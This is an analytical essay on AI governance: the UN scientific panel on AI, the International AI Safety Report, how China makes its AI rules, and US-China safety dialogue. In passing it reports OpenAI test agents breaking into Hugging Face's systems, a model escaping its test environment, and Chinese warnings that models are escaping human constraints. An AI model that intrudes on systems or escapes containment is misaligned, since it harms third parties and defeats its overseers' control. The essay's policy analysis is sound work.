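Oweke doubts that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can stay free of the technology industry, because four members work mainly for large American companies. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Morse and colleagues would have kept anyone with such ties off the main expert committee but allowed a few into its working groups.

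The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favor. Letting governments approve the panel's reports might have given Washington more reason to take part. But under the IPCC's consensus rule, a government that opposed the panel could have held up every report, so the authors' doubts about the IPCC model look well founded.

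### The panel's first publications

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The members covered health, schools, jobs, human rights, languages and the environment as well as security. They warned that if policymakers wait for clear evidence of a risk, it may be too late to act on it.

The report is so broad that it is shallow in places, as one would expect from the 2024 paper. The members gave about three pages to security, systems and the environment together, whereas the latest International AI Safety Report has seven on cyberattacks alone. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the members' definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and feared that policies based on the report would do the same. The criticism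 is fair to the definition but less so to the whole report, which states that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper. Pouget and colleagues had expected a UN process to be too slow, too broad and too political for such work. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 21 September the panel released a brief on the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its members found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

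However, most of their reasons applied to a process in which governments help write the text, which the UN had not adopted. The speed also meant less review. The panel published the brief unedited, and Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A brief on one incident also does not show that the panel could match a full yearly assessment of advanced AI. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027.

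### The yearly report still depends on Britain

The International AI Safety Report has moved towards the role that the 2024 paper gave it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks that arise in the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel. The writers have also published shorter updates between editions, such as the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that November, so readers do not have to wait a full year.

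None of the three candidates has become the report's host. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the secretariat, together with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The OECD contributed research on possible futures for AI but does not run the report. The authors had recommended keeping the British arrangement until a permanent one could replace it. Two years later it is still in place, so a change in the British government's priorities could disrupt the report. The countries named as having nominated advisers to the second edition include China but not the United States, so this report, like the UN panel, has had difficulty with the US government.

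The UN resolution does not mention the Safety Report or include a joint agreement between the two projects of the kind Carnegie and Oxford wanted. The projects are linked mostly through people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, two more members of the panel were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Mila reports that several of its members contributed to the UN's first report. These links help explain how a new panel could publish on advanced AI so quickly. They also make the two reports less independent of each other than their separate hosts suggest, so a mistake by a few influential scientists could appear in both.

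Carnegie staff also worked on the second edition of the Safety Report. Singer was one of its writers, Jane Munga was a senior adviser, and Cuéllar reviewed it informally. Their participation does not show that the 2024 paper shaped the report. The case that the paper influenced the UN is even weaker, because a UN advisory body had recommended a scientific panel before the paper appeared, and governments later rejected the paper's main advice on how to run the panel.

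## How does China regulate AI, and what could dialogue with the United States achieve?

China voted for the UN panel and nominated an adviser to the Safety Report, but it had been writing binding AI rules at home since 2021, covering recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. Matt Sheehan explained where these rules came from in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023). He thought foreigners usually made one of two mistakes. Some dismissed the rules because the Communist Party can ignore its own laws, and others cited them as a warning that China would set the rules for the whole world. Few had looked closely at what the rules required.

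### Tracing a rule to its source

Sheehan works backwards from a finished regulation. He breaks it into its terms and requirements, looks for the first appearance of each in state media and policy debates, and talks to people who advised on the drafting. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), he traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" to a 2017 campaign against Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. ByteDance's founder had told a magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief. Until then, the Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories. The regulation that followed told companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to let staff intervene in lists of trending topics.

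Sheehan built his "policy funnel" from histories like this one. It is a four-layer model of how ideas become AI regulation in China, shown here with a rule that protects food delivery workers.

| Layer | What it contributes | The rule on delivery workers |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world roots | Events that create a problem, and conditions that limit the answers | Apps set the routes, deadlines and pay of about six million drivers |
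| Xi Jinping and Party ideology | A view of which problems deserve action | Xi's campaign for "common prosperity" |
| The "world of ideas" | Debate among scholars, journalists, companies and the public | Sociologists' research, a magazine exposé and public anger |
| Party and state bureaucracies | Drafting, and bargaining between ministries | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, writes the rule |

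In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an article about delivery drivers that drew on years of surveys by sociologists. It described how two companies' algorithms had cut delivery times so far that drivers ran red lights, and some died. The article spread quickly. One company, Ele.me, let customers offer to wait five more minutes, which critics saw as passing the problem to the customer. In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" and adopt a "moderate" one. The CAC released its draft regulation in August. Article 20 of the final version requires companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.

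Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason for these provisions, which is unusually direct evidence of influence. It is less clear whether the drivers benefited. Meituan, the other company, reported that its software now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest, but Sheehan heard that the work was still grueling. The police had also been detaining drivers who led strikes for the same changes.

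Because the method begins with existing rules, it can't show how many exposés led to no regulation. Sheehan also allows ideas to move back and forth between the layers in almost any order, so the funnel is more useful for deciding whom to watch than for predicting what they will do. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had directed these regulations in detail and plenty of signs of other people's work, which corrects the common belief that Xi dictates everything. Even the term "deep synthesis", which regulators adopted in place of "deepfakes", came from a report by the technology company Tencent.

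### From registry to license

Sheehan considers the algorithm registry the most consequential part of the early rules. Companies must file details of any algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, within ten business days of launching it. The CAC also asks which datasets the company used for training, whether they include biometric data, and how the company assessed its own security. The public sees only a brief description.

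Most of China's many registries simply keep records, but after ChatGPT appeared, regulators began to withhold acceptance to the AI registry until they were satisfied with a chatbot. Filing came to resemble applying for a license. In October 2023 a standards body proposed that, to pass the tests, less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. Chinese experts were thus willing to set numerical thresholds that their European counterparts avoided, although "sensitive" here covered ideology and politics as well as race and gender.

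One expert whom the Cyberspace Administration of China consulted had pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use. China's directory instead covers the algorithms of private companies. Sheehan sees the same pattern across Chinese technology law, which he says gives people real protection from companies but none from the state.

Sheehan expected the separate rules to lead to a comprehensive AI law, much as earlier internet rules had led to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, had announced that it would start preparing a draft. Sheehan thought one could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and take another six to eighteen months to revise, which would have put a finished text at about the middle of 2026 or earlier. By February 2024 he was writing that China was still debating whether to have such a law. The Chinese news site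 ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency was promising in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation, which suggests that the law had not arrived. *China’s AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how China's leaders put economic stimulus first in the period after ChatGPT, and this may be part of the reason. Sheehan was right that narrow rules would keep coming. Regulators have since written strict rules for companion chatbots and begun work on rules for AI agents.

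### Safety, security or both

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. An official who promises an *anquan* assessment of a chatbot might mean a test of whether it would help somebody make a weapon, or of whether it would criticize the Communist Party. This ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether Chinese leaders share the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024), published that August, argued that the concern was real and growing.

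His best evidence came from scientists. Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory and once led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 about a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human beings. He and his colleagues thought that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Western scientists in 2023 in warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Such scientists have more influence in Beijing than they would in Washington, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies. But they did not all agree on how urgent the problem was. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift towards safety at once.

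Sheehan acknowledged that China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is weaker evidence of how Chinese officials view AI's risks. The declaration imposed no new duties, and the officials had often worried about being left out of international rule-making, so they had a reason to sign even if the risks did not concern them.

The Party's own documents were harder to interpret. In a July 2024 blueprint for the next five years of policy, its leaders called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. They placed the clause near food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere, so Sheehan reasonably concluded that they meant large threats to the public rather than censorship. But the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, and did not explicitly mention extreme risks. An article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper,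 did call for "frontier safety technology", and Sheehan used it as a sign of the Party's thinking. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies the writer as a provincial official, so the article may not reveal much about the national leadership.

Sheehan had written that a Chinese safety institute would be an even stronger signal. Such an institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They described a coalition of existing bodies, centered on Tsinghua University, whose main job is to represent China abroad. Some members test AI models, but CnAISDA itself does not. They found no evidence that it had its own staff or budget, whereas Britain's institute had more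 than a hundred people and £50 million a year. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

The three researchers still considered CnAISDA a victory for Yao and others who had warned of catastrophe for years, because it gave them an official platform. They thought the government had backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. That motive makes CnAISDA a weaker signal than the one Sheehan had been looking for, since a government can send representatives to meetings without restraining any company at home.

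The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which bodies under the CAC published in September 2025, deals more directly with domestic policy and covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it covers terrorists using AI to make weapons and people losing control of AI much more fully than the previous year's version did. The drafters suggested removing dangerous material from training data to address the first risk and using "circuit breakers" that could shut a system down to address the second. They offered little advice on models that anyone can download beyond calling for better assessment of security flaws.

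Framework 2.0 isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer didn't think it was written to impress foreigners, partly because the CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN the following week. Within four months, the first version had also led to a plan for technical standards, some of which, on labeling AI-generated content, were already in force.

### Colville's objection

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, had warned against this line of thinking in July 2025, naming both Sheehan and Singer. Singer had cited a pledge by seventeen Chinese companies as evidence of a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. Colville replied that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to a testing standard released by the CAC that March, and that the standard showed what the companies meant by safety in practice.

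The standard lists 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body involved in the drafting helped write sample questions in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to the state and the preservation of Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Two recommended none and praised the government's work instead, while the third suggested some programs along with official ones.

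Colville's main point is sound, although the test put only a few questions to three chatbots and the sample questions were a supplement to the standard, not part of it. Sheehan and Singer concede most of the point. They wrote a few months later that control of political content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so. They also thought China gave more weight to development than to risk. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give nonbinding documents, which contain nearly all the official Chinese language about catastrophe.

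Such documents could still become rules. The CAC already makes companies test their models before release, and it could add questions about pathogens to tests that now include questions about Taiwan. Zhou Bowen, who argued alongside Yao in Shanghai for more safety research, now leads a working group on AI safety standards, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay is much better evidence than a provincial official's article, but it does not rebut Colville's argument,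 because the Party can worry about losing control of AI while also using it to censor what people read.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and achieved little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Prospects for further talks worsened in 2025, when the new US administration turned its attention from AI's risks to its opportunities.

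According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, seems to have alarmed American officials into reconsidering. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI.

Carnegie's scholars had kept up their own contacts. Sheehan sees Track 2 dialogues, like the ones Singer convenes, as the place for less sensitive subjects. Private meetings leave little public record, so it is difficult to say what they have changed. Colville noticed that two scientists who contributed to the CAC's testing standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Carnegie's contacts evidently include people who help write China's rules, but the standard still includes political tests.

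### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), published in July, Sheehan proposed that the new official dialogue pursue a modest goal, "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because its own security required it, whatever the other did. The talks would help both do this better and let each see what precautions the other was taking.

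The two sides would mainly share warnings of new threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading a human operator. The Americans know more about this research, while the Chinese have more experience running a national system of registration and testing. Sheehan thought Americans could learn from how that system works without copying its censorship.

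Explaining how to test a model for an ability may also help somebody build that ability. Singer and colleagues found this worry among American policymakers in 2025, when there was also a proposal in Congress to restrict AI research with China. Sheehan responded that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to have it. As a precedent, the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But nobody can yet measure safety and capability that precisely, and Sheehan had admitted in 2024 that AI had no equivalent of those nuclear safety devices. When the details of testing seem too risky to share, he suggests discussing general approaches instead. Singer would also exclude some topics entirely, including specialist biological knowledge and the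 prompts that make models reveal sensitive data.

According to Sheehan, none of this requires trust. If Chinese officials say that they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can ask how they test for it, and the answers will usually show whether anybody has thought hard about the problem. This argument is persuasive but limited, because an official who fully understands a danger may still accept it for fear of falling behind. Sheehan acknowledges that understanding does not guarantee action. He argues only that talking is better than silence, because without dialogue each government will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

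Both Sheehan and Singer reject any deal in which the United States loosens its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort on problems that keep changing, and that a government doing it as a favor to a rival will do it badly. He would walk away from talks if the Chinese wanted to discuss only chips. Looser chip controls were what the Chinese most wanted in Geneva, so the plan assumes that they now worry about extreme risks for their own reasons. The evidence for that is better than it was in 2024, but it still consists mostly of scientists' work and nonbinding documents.

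Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach of parallel effort might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. He does not say what would show that it was no longer enough. One possible sign is a model so dangerous that neither country could safely build it while the other raced ahead, because parallel effort gives neither side a way to make the other stop.

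### The hotline and the state dinner

A week before Xi came to Washington in September 2026, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about. Xi told Trump that they could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to the Chinese account reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

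Jeffrey Prescott, a Carnegie colleague who works on American foreign policy, was scathing in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott 2026). He contrasted the state dinner, which technology executives attended, with what their companies were disclosing at the time. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment. Prescott thought the hotline might be only an understanding that the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls, and he cited a report that China had not explicitly agreed to it. The joint announcement, made four days before his article, seems to answer the doubt about China's agreement, but not his objection that nobody had explained how the channel would work.

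Prescott noted that better designs existed and linked to one by Lucy Luo, a visiting researcher at Carnegie. Luo proposed a hotline that would correct the failings of earlier crisis lines and meet the demands of the most advanced AI. It would complement Sheehan's plan, which aims to prevent accidents and would help less once one has begun.

Trump is the most important sceptic of going further. He told the UN that week that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and after meeting Xi he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Sheehan's approach may have a better chance than a treaty in the face of that attitude, because neither president would have to accept limits from abroad. But it depends on each government wanting safer AI at home, and Prescott saw no sign that Trump intended more than improvised measures.

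China also has another forum for cooperation on AI. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the EU, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). The new body cannot replace talks with Washington on the most advanced models, because the United States has most of the leading developers and is not a member. On 23 November the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, held a discussion titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* on how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel (Brookings 2026).
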